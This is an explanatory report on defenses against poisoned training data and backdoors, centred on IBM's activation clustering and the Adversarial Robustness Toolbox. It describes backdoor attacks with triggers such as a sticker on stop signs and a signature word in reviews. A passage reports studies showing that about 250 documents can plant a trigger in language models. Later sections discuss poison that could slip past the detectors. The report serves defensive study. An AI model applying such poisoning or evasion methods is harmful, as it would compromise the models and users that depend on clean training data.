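# IBM Research's defenses against backdoors and poisoned training data

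## Poisoned training data and backdoors

A poisoning attack tampers with training data to change what the trained model does. Some attackers want to make the model worse overall. Others want to plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model misclassify inputs carrying a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally on all others. From 2017 on, IBM Research published methods for finding poisoned samples and removing the backdoors they create. The best known is activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*.

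### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. To build one, developers collect samples, attach a label to each, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters until its answers agree with the labels as closely as possible. In a neural network the parameters are weights and biases, and each input passes through a series of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the work of one layer as

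aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Layer i multiplies the previous layer's outputs aᵢ₋₁ by its weights wᵢ, adds its biases bᵢ and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. For the first layer, aᵢ₋₁ is the network's input, such as the pixels of a photograph. The results aᵢ are the layer's activations. An output layer then converts the last hidden layer's activations into one probability per class, and the network predicts the most probable class.

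The training algorithm has no information about the correct classes other than the labels. If a thousand pictures of cats are labeled "dog", a network that classifies them as dogs scores well on the measure used in training. The network's output depends on the input only through the last hidden layer, so the activations there contain all the information that decides the class, which matters for all of IBM's later work. Two images can have the same label but very different activations.

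### The stop sign with a sticker

The first known poisoning attacks aimed at general damage, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In an early case that NIST cites, attackers put long runs of words from ordinary mail into messages that a spam filter would learn from as spam, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Operators can usually spot such attacks because accuracy and the other standard metrics fall. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes targeted poisoning, which makes a model fail on a few chosen inputs without any trigger.

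A backdoor barely changes a model's standard metrics. Gu and colleagues showed this with a network that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. They took training images of stop signs, pasted in a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, labeled the altered images as speed limits and added them to the training set. In this report's terms, the stop sign is the source class (the poisoned sample's true class), the speed limit is the target class (the class the attacker wants the model to predict) and the yellow square is the trigger.

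The network trained on this mixture scored 89.3% on clean images, compared with 90.0% for one trained on unpoisoned data. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

The backdoor did some damage that the averages don't show. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, or to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. Someone with a network without a backdoor to compare against might have become suspicious. But the victim seldom has one, and on its own, 83% accuracy for one class looks like an ordinary weakness.

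A normal test set does not reveal the backdoor because its images do not carry the trigger. Only the attacker knows what the trigger is, so the defender cannot add it to the test. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) make the same argument in *Neural Trojans* about networks bought from a vendor. The buyer can test only with legitimate data, on which the compromised network works correctly. Taking the test set from the same untrusted collection as the training data does not help either, because the stickered stop signs in it would have the attacker's labels, and the test would count the backdoored answers as correct.

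### What the attacker can touch

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter some fraction of the training samples and their labels, but cannot interfere with the training process or the finished model. Their examples are a malicious data curator, a crowdsourcing worker and a compromised data source. The defender trains the network in-house and has the whole training set, including the poisoned samples.

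They define a successful attack by two conditions. Let F be the network that clean data would have produced, Fₚ the network trained on the poisoned data, and T the operation that adds the trigger. Fₚ(T(x)) must equal the target class for inputs x from the source class, and Fₚ(x) must equal F(x) for every input x without the trigger. The traffic-sign figures show that real attacks meet the second condition only approximately.

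Gu and colleagues had assumed a stronger attacker, one who controls training. In their scenario, a user sends a dataset and a network design to an outside trainer, or downloads a ready-made model. The trainer may add samples, change settings such as the learning rate, or set the weights by hand. In one experiment, they retrained a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. They also tried multiplying the input weights of the units that respond to the trigger by 20 before retraining, which an attacker who can only add samples to a dataset cannot do. Accuracy then fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger.

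Anyone choosing a defense needs to know whether the attacker supplied the training data or trained the model before comparing detection rates. If the attacker trained the model, the poisoned samples stay with the attacker, and even a good detection method will find nothing in the user's clean copy of the data. Both attacks remain possible. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints can each lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine.

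In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters training samples but cannot control their labels, so each poisoned sample still looks correctly labeled. NIST notes that these attacks typically need more poisoned samples but are more realistic, for instance in malware detection, where attackers can submit files and antivirus tools label them.

### How to score a defense

Four measures recur in the tests of these defenses. Suppose a training set of 5,000 traffic-sign images includes 1,000 labeled as speed limits, and 100 of these are actually stickered stop signs. The poisoned images make up 10% of the class and 2% of the dataset. Papers report both kinds of percentage, which are easy to confuse. A defense flags 120 images in the class, of which 90 are poisoned and 30 are clean. The defender deletes all 120, retrains the model, and tests it on 200 stickered stop signs and 2,000 clean images.

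| Measure | What it is a share of | Result (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Poisoned samples: how many the defense flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False alarm rate | Clean samples: how many the defense flags | 30 of 900, or 3.3% |
| Attack success rate after retraining | Test inputs with the trigger: how many the new model assigns to the target class | 120 of 200, or 60% (92% before) |
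| Accuracy on clean inputs | Test inputs without the trigger: how many the new model gets right | 1,892 of 2,000, or 94.6% (95.0% before) |

In a hypothetical case, a defense catches 90 of 100 poisoned images, but the backdoor still works more than half the time after retraining because the ten missed images are enough to teach it to the model again. Real attacks vary widely in how many poisoned samples they need, so a detection rate alone doesn't show whether the backdoor has been removed. Checking this requires testing the retrained model on inputs that contain the trigger. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves already have such inputs, but a defender in the field has them only after finding the poison.

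Some papers, including the one by Chen and colleagues, report detection as accuracy and F1 score instead. Accuracy here is the share of all samples, poisoned and clean, that the defense classifies correctly. It makes a defense look better than it is when poison is rare. A defense that flagged nothing in the invented class would score 90%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. It is 82% in the example and zero for the defense that flags nothing.

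### What defenders had by 2018

One family of defenses judged training samples by their effect on performance. In a method called RONI, as NIST describes it, the defender excludes each sample that lowers the model's accuracy when added. Chen and colleagues raise two objections to such methods and to IBM's own provenance-based defense of 2017. First, the number of retrainings is on the order of the size of the dataset, which is infeasible for a deep network. Second, the defender has no test inputs with the trigger, so the stickered stop signs have no visible effect on accuracy and pass the check. The second objection is more serious because faster computers would not resolve it.

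Outlier detection avoids the retraining by looking for samples far from the rest of the data, but it needs an example of what normal data looks like. Chen and colleagues point out that a leading method of this type, published in 2017, is much less effective without trusted data (samples the defender knows are clean). The method's practical algorithm also covered support vector machines, an older type of classifier, but not neural networks.

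Liu and colleagues did design their defenses for backdoors. They worked with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used digits printed in computer fonts as the trigger. Their compromised networks gave the attacker's chosen answer to 99.2% of the printed digits. They tried three remedies:

- A filter in front of the network, built from decision trees, rejected 99.8% of the trigger inputs. It also rejected 12.2% of the legitimate ones, or about 1,220 of the 10,000 in the test, which would be hard to live with where triggers are rare.
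- Further training on clean, labeled samples cut the attack success rate to 5.9%, at a cost of about two percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs.
- An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, redrew each image before the classifier saw it. Trained only on legitimate digits, it distorted the printed ones enough to disable 90.2% of them, and clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points on average.

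These results are respectable, but they depend on a lot of trusted data. The filter and the autoencoder each used 60,000 legitimate samples, as many as were used to train the original network. The further training needed more than 10,000 to bring the attack success rate below 10%. These defenses may suit a company that buys a finished network and has good data of its own. They make little sense for the defender IBM had in mind, whose training data is suspect. A defender with 60,000 samples known to be clean could train on those and discard the rest.

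Fine-pruning, a 2018 method from a group that included two of the BadNets researchers, removes units that stay dormant on clean inputs, stops when accuracy falls to a set limit, and then trains the network a little more. Chen and colleagues object that it, too, needs a trusted set and that it loses some accuracy. They claim that activation clustering was, to their knowledge, the first method to detect backdoor poison in a training set without trusted data.

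### How practical poisoning is now

Early backdoor experiments used a lot of poisoned data. Gu and colleagues remarked that their attack on handwritten digits succeeded even when backdoored images made up only 10% of the training set. Attacks on large language models, which learn from text collected across the web, have turned out to need far less poisoned data.

In October 2025 Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that they had trained 72 models on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. According to Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents were enough to make models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, reliably produce gibberish after the phrase, but 100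 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for behavior more harmful than gibberish, and that attackers still face the problem of getting their documents into the training data.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who posts comments on public web pages. They estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would get through collection and filtering into the training data. At that rate, placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated commenting tools.

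## Activation clustering, step by step

A backdoored network labels both a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker on it "speed limit". It bases the first answer on the features of speed limit signs and the second on the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to show in the network's activations and designed activation clustering to find it. IBM released the method as the `ActivationDefence` class of its open-source Python library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox ("the Toolbox"). The Toolbox's documentation page *art.defences.detector.poison* lists the settings.

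### From training data to two clusters

The defender first trains a network on the whole untrusted dataset, including any poisoned samples, because the method looks for traces of a backdoor that the network has learned. `ActivationDefence` takes the trained network as `classifier`, the training samples as `x_train` and their labels as `y_train`.

Next, the defender runs every training sample through the network and stores the activations of the last hidden layer as one row of numbers per sample. Chen and colleagues found that using this layer alone improved detection on the MNIST digits. Earlier layers respond to low-level features, which have little to do with poisoning and may only add noise.

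The defender then sorts the rows by class. The paper's text groups samples by label, but its pseudocode groups them by the class the network predicts. The two groupings mostly agree on training data because the network has learned the false labels along with the true ones. They differ when the network failed to learn a poisoned sample's false label and still assigns the sample to its source class. Grouping by label keeps that sample in the target class with the other poisoned samples.

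A hidden layer can produce a very large number of activations, and near and far points become hard to tell apart in a space with that many dimensions. Chen and colleagues therefore reduced each row to 10 numbers before clustering. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components, and found it more effective than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Six or 14 components worked about as well. In the Toolbox, `nb_dims` sets the number of components and `reduce` sets the technique. The default is PCA, so following the paper requires setting `reduce` to `FastICA`.

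The last step before a verdict is k-means clustering with k = 2. The algorithm places two centers among the points, assigns each point to the nearer center, moves each center to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The researchers also tried DBSCAN, Gaussian mixture models and affinity propagation, but k-means did best on speed and accuracy. The Toolbox supports only k-means, and `nb_clusters` sets the number of clusters.

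K-means with k = 2 always returns two clusters, even for a class with no poisoned samples. A split is therefore not evidence of poisoning, and the defender needs a rule for deciding whether either cluster is suspect.

### Three decision rules

Chen and colleagues propose three rules. The simplest is **relative size**. In their experiments, k-means separated poisoned samples from clean ones more than 99% of the time, and it tended to split clean classes roughly in half. The defender picks p, the largest percentage of a class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned, and flags any cluster that holds less than p% of the class.

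The Toolbox's default rule, `smaller`, is cruder because it has no cutoff. It flags the smaller cluster of a class even if the split is 49 to 51. In the ten clean classes for which Chen and colleagues report a split, the smaller cluster held between 30% and 47% of the samples, about 40% on average. A defender who runs the default on clean data and deletes everything it flags could expect to lose a similar share of the dataset. The documentation lists one alternative, `distance`, which uses the distance between clusters. The 2018 paper did not test it.

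The **silhouette score** measures whether two clusters describe the data well. For sample i, let a(i) be its mean distance to the other samples in its own cluster and b(i) its mean distance to the samples in the other cluster. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

The value lies between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 for a sample deep inside its own cluster and close to 0 for one on the border. The class's score is the average over its samples. If this score is high, the defender flags the smaller cluster, on the assumption that the attacker could not poison more than half the class. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. They prefer one calibrated on trusted data, but the defender they describe usually has none.

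*Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* (2024) used synthetic data to show that the usual silhouette score, a plain average over all samples, can mislead when clusters differ greatly in size, because the large cluster dominates. Averaging within each cluster first and then across clusters was much more reliable. Poisoned classes tend to produce clusters of very different sizes, so it makes sense to compute both averages.

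In **exclusionary reclassification**, the defender removes the suspect cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed samples. If these are stop signs with the backdoor sticker, the new network has not been trained to link the sticker to the wrong label, so it should classify most of them as stop signs. Let l be the number of removed samples that the new network assigns to their given label, and p the number that it assigns to the most common other class. (This p is not the percentage in the size rule.) The cluster is considered clean if the score l/p is above a threshold T, and poisoned if it is below. If the cluster is poisoned, the most common other class is the presumed source class. The recommended default for T is 1.

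This rule requires at least one additional training run, but Chen and colleagues judged it the best of the three and used it in their main experiments. According to a changelog on Safety CLI, developers added it to the Toolbox's `ActivationDefence` class in a later release. It is off by default because its threshold, `ex_re_threshold`, defaults to `None`. Without a threshold, `detect_poison` skips the recheck and uses only the size rule. The default settings therefore use PCA where the paper used ICA, and the crudest size rule where the paper used retraining, so poor results with them are weak evidence about the published procedure.

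Setting `ex_re_threshold` to 1 turns the recheck on. It applies only to clusters that the chosen size or distance rule has already marked as suspicious. With `smaller`, the larger cluster of a class is never rechecked, which matters if the attacker poisoned more than half of the class. If a cluster still looks suspicious after the recheck, the Toolbox adds the presumed source class to its report and stores corrected labels in `y_train_relabelled`.

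Other libraries implement activation clustering differently. TrojanVision's *training_filtering* uses ICA by default and flags a cluster if it holds less than 35% of a class and the silhouette score is above 0.1. BackdoorBench's *defense.ac* uses PCA and offers four rules for flagging clusters. A published result for "activation clustering" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which implementation was used.

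### A worked example with movie reviews

One of the 2018 experiments used a network that sorts Rotten Tomatoes movie reviews into positive and negative. The researchers added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive reviews, labeled them negative and put them into the training set. The trained network classified positive reviews as negative whenever they ended with the signature. K-means split the negative class into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews.

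*Relative size.* The smaller cluster holds 479 of 5,277 reviews, or 9.1%. A defender who had set p at 10 would flag it. One who had set p at 5, thinking that an attacker could hardly manage more, would let it pass, because the cluster is larger than the cutoff. Guessing too low is the dangerous error with this rule. (The paper puts the poison at 10%, which matches 479 as a share of the 4,798 other reviews rather than of the whole class.)

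*Silhouette score.* The class scored 0.30, twice the upper end of the suggested threshold range. The same class without poison scored 0.07.

In exclusionary reclassification, the new network assigned 95% of the 479 removed reviews to the positive class and 5% to the negative class, their given label. That makes l/p about 24/455, or 0.05, though the published score is 0.01. Both values are far below 1, and the presumed source class, positive, is correct.

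Before deleting anything, a person can look at what the cluster contains. For text, Chen and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together. They first cut words to their stems and removed filler words and the dataset's most common topic words, so that differences between clusters would stand out. The main words of the large cluster included "bad", "dull", "never" and "enough". In the small cluster, "travelerthehors" was the top word in both topics, followed by words such as "good", "fun" and "funni", which are odd in negative reviews. One review in this cluster read "Best indie of the year, so far -travelerthehorse".

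For images, they shrank every picture in a cluster and tiled them into a mosaic. The mosaic of the suspect speed limit cluster showed stop signs with a Post-it note. They also averaged the images in each cluster pixel by pixel. For the digit 0, one average looked like a 0 and the other like a 9, the source class of the poison. The Toolbox draws the mosaics with `visualize_clusters`, which needs the images from before any preprocessing, and `plot_clusters` shows the activations as a three-dimensional scatter plot. For text, a defender has to run the topic analysis separately.

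### The detection tests

The MNIST experiment used a small convolutional network and a trigger of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner of the image. The researchers labeled digits with the trigger as the next digit up, so 0s became 1s, 1s became 2s, and 9s became 0s. With 10% of the data poisoned, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean samples with 99.97% accuracy and an F1 score of 99.96%. Results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical.

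For comparison, the researchers applied the same ICA and k-means steps to the raw pixels. At 10% poison, accuracy was 58.6%, below the 90% that a defense would score by flagging nothing, and the F1 score was 15.8%. At 33% poison, accuracy rose to 90.8% and the F1 score to 86.4%. So most of the separation comes from the trained network's activations, especially when there is less poison.

Chen and colleagues cut traffic signs out of the LISA dataset of video frames from a moving car, sorted them into five classes and repeated the attack with the Post-it note. Accuracy and F1 score were both 100% at poisoned shares of 15% and 33%. Both were also 100% for the movie reviews.

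Two features of these tests limit what the near-perfect figures mean. Every class in the main MNIST experiment was a target, so there was no clean class that the method could have wrongly flagged. The tests also used large shares of poisoned data. None covers a share much below 10% of the target class, and according to a footnote, the LISA backdoor did not take hold at 10% or less.

The researchers also tested the method on classes containing several kinds of object, because k-means might separate those kinds and leave the poison spread over both clusters. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, "7+", and poisoned it with 6s, then with a mixture of 4s, 5s and 6s. They also used the merged class as a source of poison. In the traffic data, they used both stop signs and speed limits to poison the warning sign class, which includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and road dips.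 Accuracy was at least 99.9% in every case. The lowest F1 score was 99.68%, for the 7+ class with poison from three digits.

They reason that training never required the network to tell a 7 from a 9 within the merged class, so the activations of the two stay close together. The network does have to tell 4s from 7+, and a poisoned 4 still looks mostly like a 4. A plot of the activations fits this account, with the poisoned samples lying near the legitimate 4s, 5s and 6s and apart from the class whose label they carry.

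The same explanation suggests that poison whose activations resemble those of the target class could defeat the method. Chen and colleagues thought this would be hard for an attacker who controls neither the network's design nor its training settings. Perturbations tuned on the training samples might not work on new inputs, and computing one for each new input would be less convenient than using a sticker. They saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" but called for more work. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation now links to a later paper on the method's limitations.

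### How well the rules told poisoned classes from clean ones

The detection figures mostly show that k-means separates the samples correctly. Chen and colleagues also tested whether a rule could then recognize the poisoned cluster, using ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the poisoned version and the second is for the clean one.

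| Class | Share of class in smaller cluster | Silhouette score | Reclassification score (l/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.18 |
| Digit 1 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0 / 8.92 |
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 3 | 15% / 44% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 6.49 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Digit 5 | 15% / 37% | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0 / 9.4 |
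| Digits 7+ | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.74 |
| Speed limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

Poison is hardest to detect in the warning-sign class. The researchers poisoned 30% of the class so that the network would learn both backdoors, and k-means produced a cluster of 29%. A defender who expects at most 20% poison would accept the class as clean, and a 30% cutoff would not separate it from two clean classes, digit 4 and 7+. Only exclusionary reclassification identifies the poison, because the silhouette score is 0.09 with or without it. That contradicts the paper's statement that poisoned classes consistently scored higher than their clean versions, at least to two decimal places.

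The suggested silhouette thresholds also make errors elsewhere. A cutoff of 0.10 would flag three clean classes that scored 0.11, and digit 2 scored exactly 0.10. A cutoff of 0.15 would raise no false alarms, but it would miss digit 2, the speed limit signs and the warning signs. A cutoff of 0.12 does best here, catching eight of ten poisoned classes with no false alarms, but it was chosen after seeing which classes were poisoned. TrojanVision's combined rule, applied to these numbers, would miss the warning signs and wrongly flag the clean 7+ class.

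Exclusionary reclassification gets all 20 cases right. The highest score for a poisoned class is 0.13 and the lowest for a clean one is 3.54, so the exact threshold hardly matters. But some of the published scores don't follow from the percentages printed with them. For the clean warning signs, the new network assigned 100% of the removed samples to their given label, but a score of 5.83 would require that figure to be about 85% or less. None of the discrepancies would move a class across the threshold of 1, though they make the individual scores poor benchmarks for checking a new implementation.

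The presumed source class should be treated with a little more caution, because the new network recognized only 45% of the poisoned samples removed from the speed limit class as stop signs and scattered the rest over other classes. The rule still worked because almost none were classified as "speed limit".

### Repairing the network

Once the defender has found the poisoned samples, they can delete them and retrain the network from scratch. Chen and colleagues propose a faster method, which is to relabel the samples with their source class and continue training the existing network on them until it converges. The network then sees many examples in which the trigger is present and the correct label is still "stop sign".

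On MNIST this took 14 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 80 for retraining from scratch. Each of the 14 epochs also took less computation, because it covered only the relabeled samples rather than the full dataset. For a network trained with 33% poison, the repair reduced the test error for each digit on a mixture of clean and trigger images from 31–35% to 0–1.6%.

The paper does not give a separate attack success rate, but its error rates allow a rough estimate. An error of about a third would fit a test set in which a third of the images carried the trigger and the backdoor worked on nearly all of them. If so, the average error of 0.7% after the repair means that at most about 2% of trigger images were still misclassified. This is a good result, but only for one dataset and an easy trigger.

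Relabeling depends on knowing the right source class. Exclusionary reclassification supplies one class per cluster, which is not enough when the poisoned samples come from several classes, as with the warning signs. The defender would then have to sort the cluster further or delete it.

Trusted-AI, which maintains the Toolbox, added a repair function in *ART 0.7.0*. The current version, `relabel_poison_ground_truth`, takes the poisoned samples and their true labels, trains on 70% of them by default and tests on the remaining 30%. Its default target is a backdoor success rate of no more than 1%, with a limit of 50 epochs. A variant, `relabel_poison_cross_validation`, uses ten-fold cross-validation. Both measure success only on poison the defender has already found, so a second backdoor with a different trigger, if the clustering missed it, would not affect the result.

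## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and IBM's other defenses

Activation clustering suits a defender who has the training data and can train a network on it. IBM researchers also published methods for defenders who know more, such as which sensor or user account supplied each sample, and for those who have less, perhaps only a finished model that someone else trained. The Toolbox contains some of these methods, along with methods from outside IBM.

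### The library and its upkeep

IBM launched the Toolbox in April 2018. At first it dealt mostly with evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model without touching its training. Version 0.3.0, which IBM announced at the Black Hat USA security conference that August, added activation clustering. In the announcement, *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, IBM Research said a key next problem was attackers who know about a defense and work around it.

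For a while, the toolbox gave poisoning little attention. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes 18 evasion attacks but only one poisoning detector, activation clustering. Version 1.4.0 added Neural Cleanse, a method from outside IBM, in 2020. According to the release notes in Safety's *Adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, Neural Cleanse was the library's first defense to take a possibly poisoned model and return a repaired one.

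IBM donated the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's organization for open-source AI, in July 2020, according to the project's site. LF AI (2020) accepted it as an "incubation" project, and the organization, now called LF AI & Data, later promoted it to "graduate" status. On IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page, which dates from around the time of the donation, IBM wrote that its own team led the development.

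Releases have since become rare. In June 2026, the latest version on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* was 1.20.1, from July 7, 2025, with about 28,000 downloads in the previous 30 days. The code was last changed on December 12, 2025, according to OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*. Version 1.20.0 removed support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, which older experiments may use (NewReleases, *ART 1.20.0*).

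The library itself has a security flaw in versions through 1.20.1. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, the library's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning pipelines, loads model files without restricting their contents, so a malicious file can run an attacker's code during a robustness test. The flaw doesn't affect the poison detectors, but people who test models from strangers are the most likely to encounter such a file.

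The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox now has four poison detectors: activation clustering, the provenance defense, RONI and spectral signatures. It also includes tools for repairing poisoned models, as well as Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so a few poisoned samples can affect only a few votes.

### When the defender knows where each sample came from

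IBM's first poisoning defense, from 2017, relies on records of where data came from. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues reasoned that an attacker can usually corrupt only some of the sources, such as a few sensors, Twitter accounts or credit cards. If one sample is poisoned, others from the same source probably are too, so it makes sense to judge them together.

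The defender groups the untrusted samples by source. For each group, they train one model with it and one without it, and compare their accuracy on trusted data. If the model does better without the group, they drop the group. The method works with any supervised learning algorithm, but the attacker must not be able to falsify the records of origin. The researchers point to systems that sign each record cryptographically or store it on a blockchain.

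A second variant needs no trusted data. The defender randomly splits each source's samples into a training half and an evaluation half. When testing a source, the defender removes its samples from both halves, because any left in the evaluation half could skew the result. In a simulation with one input variable x, the correct answer switches from 0 to 1 around x = 0, but 30 poisoned samples moved the model's switching point to 2.84. Removing them from the training half moved it back to −0.20. Accuracy still fell from 82% to 78% when measured on an evaluation half that contained the source's poisoned samples, so the source would have passed the test. When its samples were removed from both halves, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%.

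The researchers compared their provenance defense with RONI ("reject on negative impact"), which tests samples one at a time and always needs trusted data. With 1,000 samples from ten devices, RONI takes at least 1,000 training runs, while the provenance defense takes about ten. A single poisoned sample may also change accuracy too little to notice, but a hundred from the same device have a visible effect.

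The 2017 experiments tested support vector machines against two poisoning attacks. The first, on a synthetic dataset with two features and two classes, flipped labels and moved samples toward the other class. With 200 poisoned samples from two of twelve devices, it lowered accuracy by about 20%. The provenance defense needed at least 120 trusted samples to help, and with 280 it came close to a model trained only on clean data. RONI did poorly even with more trusted samples. The second attack targeted a classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 0s, and it used gradient ascent to compute the poisoned samples. Against this attack, 90 trusted samples helped the provenance defense a lot, and 150 were nearly enough for perfect results.

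The defense's effect depends on the size of the groups. When each device supplied ten samples and the attacker controlled 20% of the devices, the defense raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, while RONI barely improved it. With 50 samples per device and 10% of the devices under attack, the defense lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%, while RONI raised it to 89.0%. A false alarm does a lot of harm here because the defender loses everything an honest device supplied.

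A 2018 version for networks of sensors, described by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, addresses this problem. Their example is a regulator that trains a model on data from sensors around factories, whose managers would like the model to be lenient. The defender first calibrates the method by repeatedly adding a group of *trusted* samples to the training data and recording how much accuracy changes. In the experiments, the researchers ran 20 such trials and flagged a source only if its effect on accuracy exceeded the mean by more than one standard deviation.

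When the data comes from many sources, a single source may have almost no effect on the full model. The defender can then train on 10 to 20 randomly chosen groups, with and without the suspect group, and average the result over several draws.

They also considered attackers who control two devices. In a simulation, device A's poison shifted the model's decision boundary, and device B placed falsely labeled samples between the true boundary and the shifted one. Removing A then lowered accuracy from 89% to 78%, because the corrected model disagreed with B's labels. This made A look honest, but B was still detectable. The researchers therefore recommend rechecking the cleared devices each time another one turns out to be poisoned, although the number of training runs then grows with the square of the number of devices.

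With 300 trusted samples, the 2018 version still improved accuracy when the attacker controlled 70% of the devices. The 2017 paper had reported no gain from 50% upward in a similar test, although its own table shows clear gains at 50% for devices that supplied fewer samples. Without trusted data, the 2018 version helped only while less than 25% of the data was poisoned. (The paper's related-work section claims that it still helps at 25%, which its results contradict.)

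In the Toolbox, `ProvenanceDefense` takes the origin of each sample as `p_train` and any trusted data as `x_val` and `y_val`. The documentation doesn't explain the `eps` setting, which defaults to 0.2. If the defense flags a source as poisoned only when removing it raises accuracy by at least `eps`, the default would miss a source that lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, and most users will want a lower value.

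These defenses catch poisoned data that makes the model perform worse. They would miss the source of a backdoor, an objection Chen and colleagues raised to both RONI and the provenance defense.

The variant without trusted data could help the attacker. If two sources use the same trigger, the evaluation half contains triggered samples with false labels, and a model with a working backdoor scores better on them than a clean model. Baracaldo and colleagues list backdoors among the dangers in the introduction to their 2018 paper, but they test only poison that lowers accuracy.

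### When the defender has the data but not its history

For a dataset of unknown origin, the Toolbox offers activation clustering and spectral signatures. Tran, Li and Mądry of MIT introduced spectral signatures in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). Both methods use activations, but activation clustering splits each class in two, while spectral signatures ranks the samples in a class by how unusual they are and removes the most unusual ones.

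The defender trains a network on all the data and collects the activations R(xᵢ) for every sample xᵢ in a class. Let R̄ be their mean. The defender subtracts it from each row and uses singular value decomposition to find v, the direction in which the activations vary most. The outlier score of a sample is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

or its squared distance from the mean along that direction. If a backdoor has given the poisoned samples a strong common signal, v tends to point from the clean samples toward them. Since they are the minority, they also lie farther from the mean and get the highest scores.

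The score has no natural cutoff, so the defender has to supply an upper bound ε on the number of poisoned samples in a class. The algorithm removes the 1.5ε samples with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch on the rest.

It does this for every class, because it has no step for deciding whether a class is clean. Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 5,000 images, an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to one of them, and the defender guesses ε correctly. The algorithm then discards 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean. Activation clustering can leave a clean class intact if its decision rule works.

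Tran and colleagues also prove that the ranking separates poison from clean data if the squared distance between the two groups' mean activations is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of each group's activations in any direction. The required squared distance is 60σ² when 10% of the class is poisoned and 600σ² at 1%. The method may work with less separation, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

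They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with triggers as small as one pixel. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In most runs, no more than a handful remained after one round of removal, and attack success fell to within about a percentage point of the rate for a clean network. In the worst case in their main results, planes labeled as birds, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but attack success still dropped from 74.2% to 2.0%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class.

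The attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) was much harder to detect. Its poisoned images carry no visible trigger and have labels that look correct. The researchers gave the defense the class that contained the poison and had it flag 135 images, though only 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and in its best case it found almost half. The researchers attribute the failure to the activations of poisoned and clean samples, which were barely separated.

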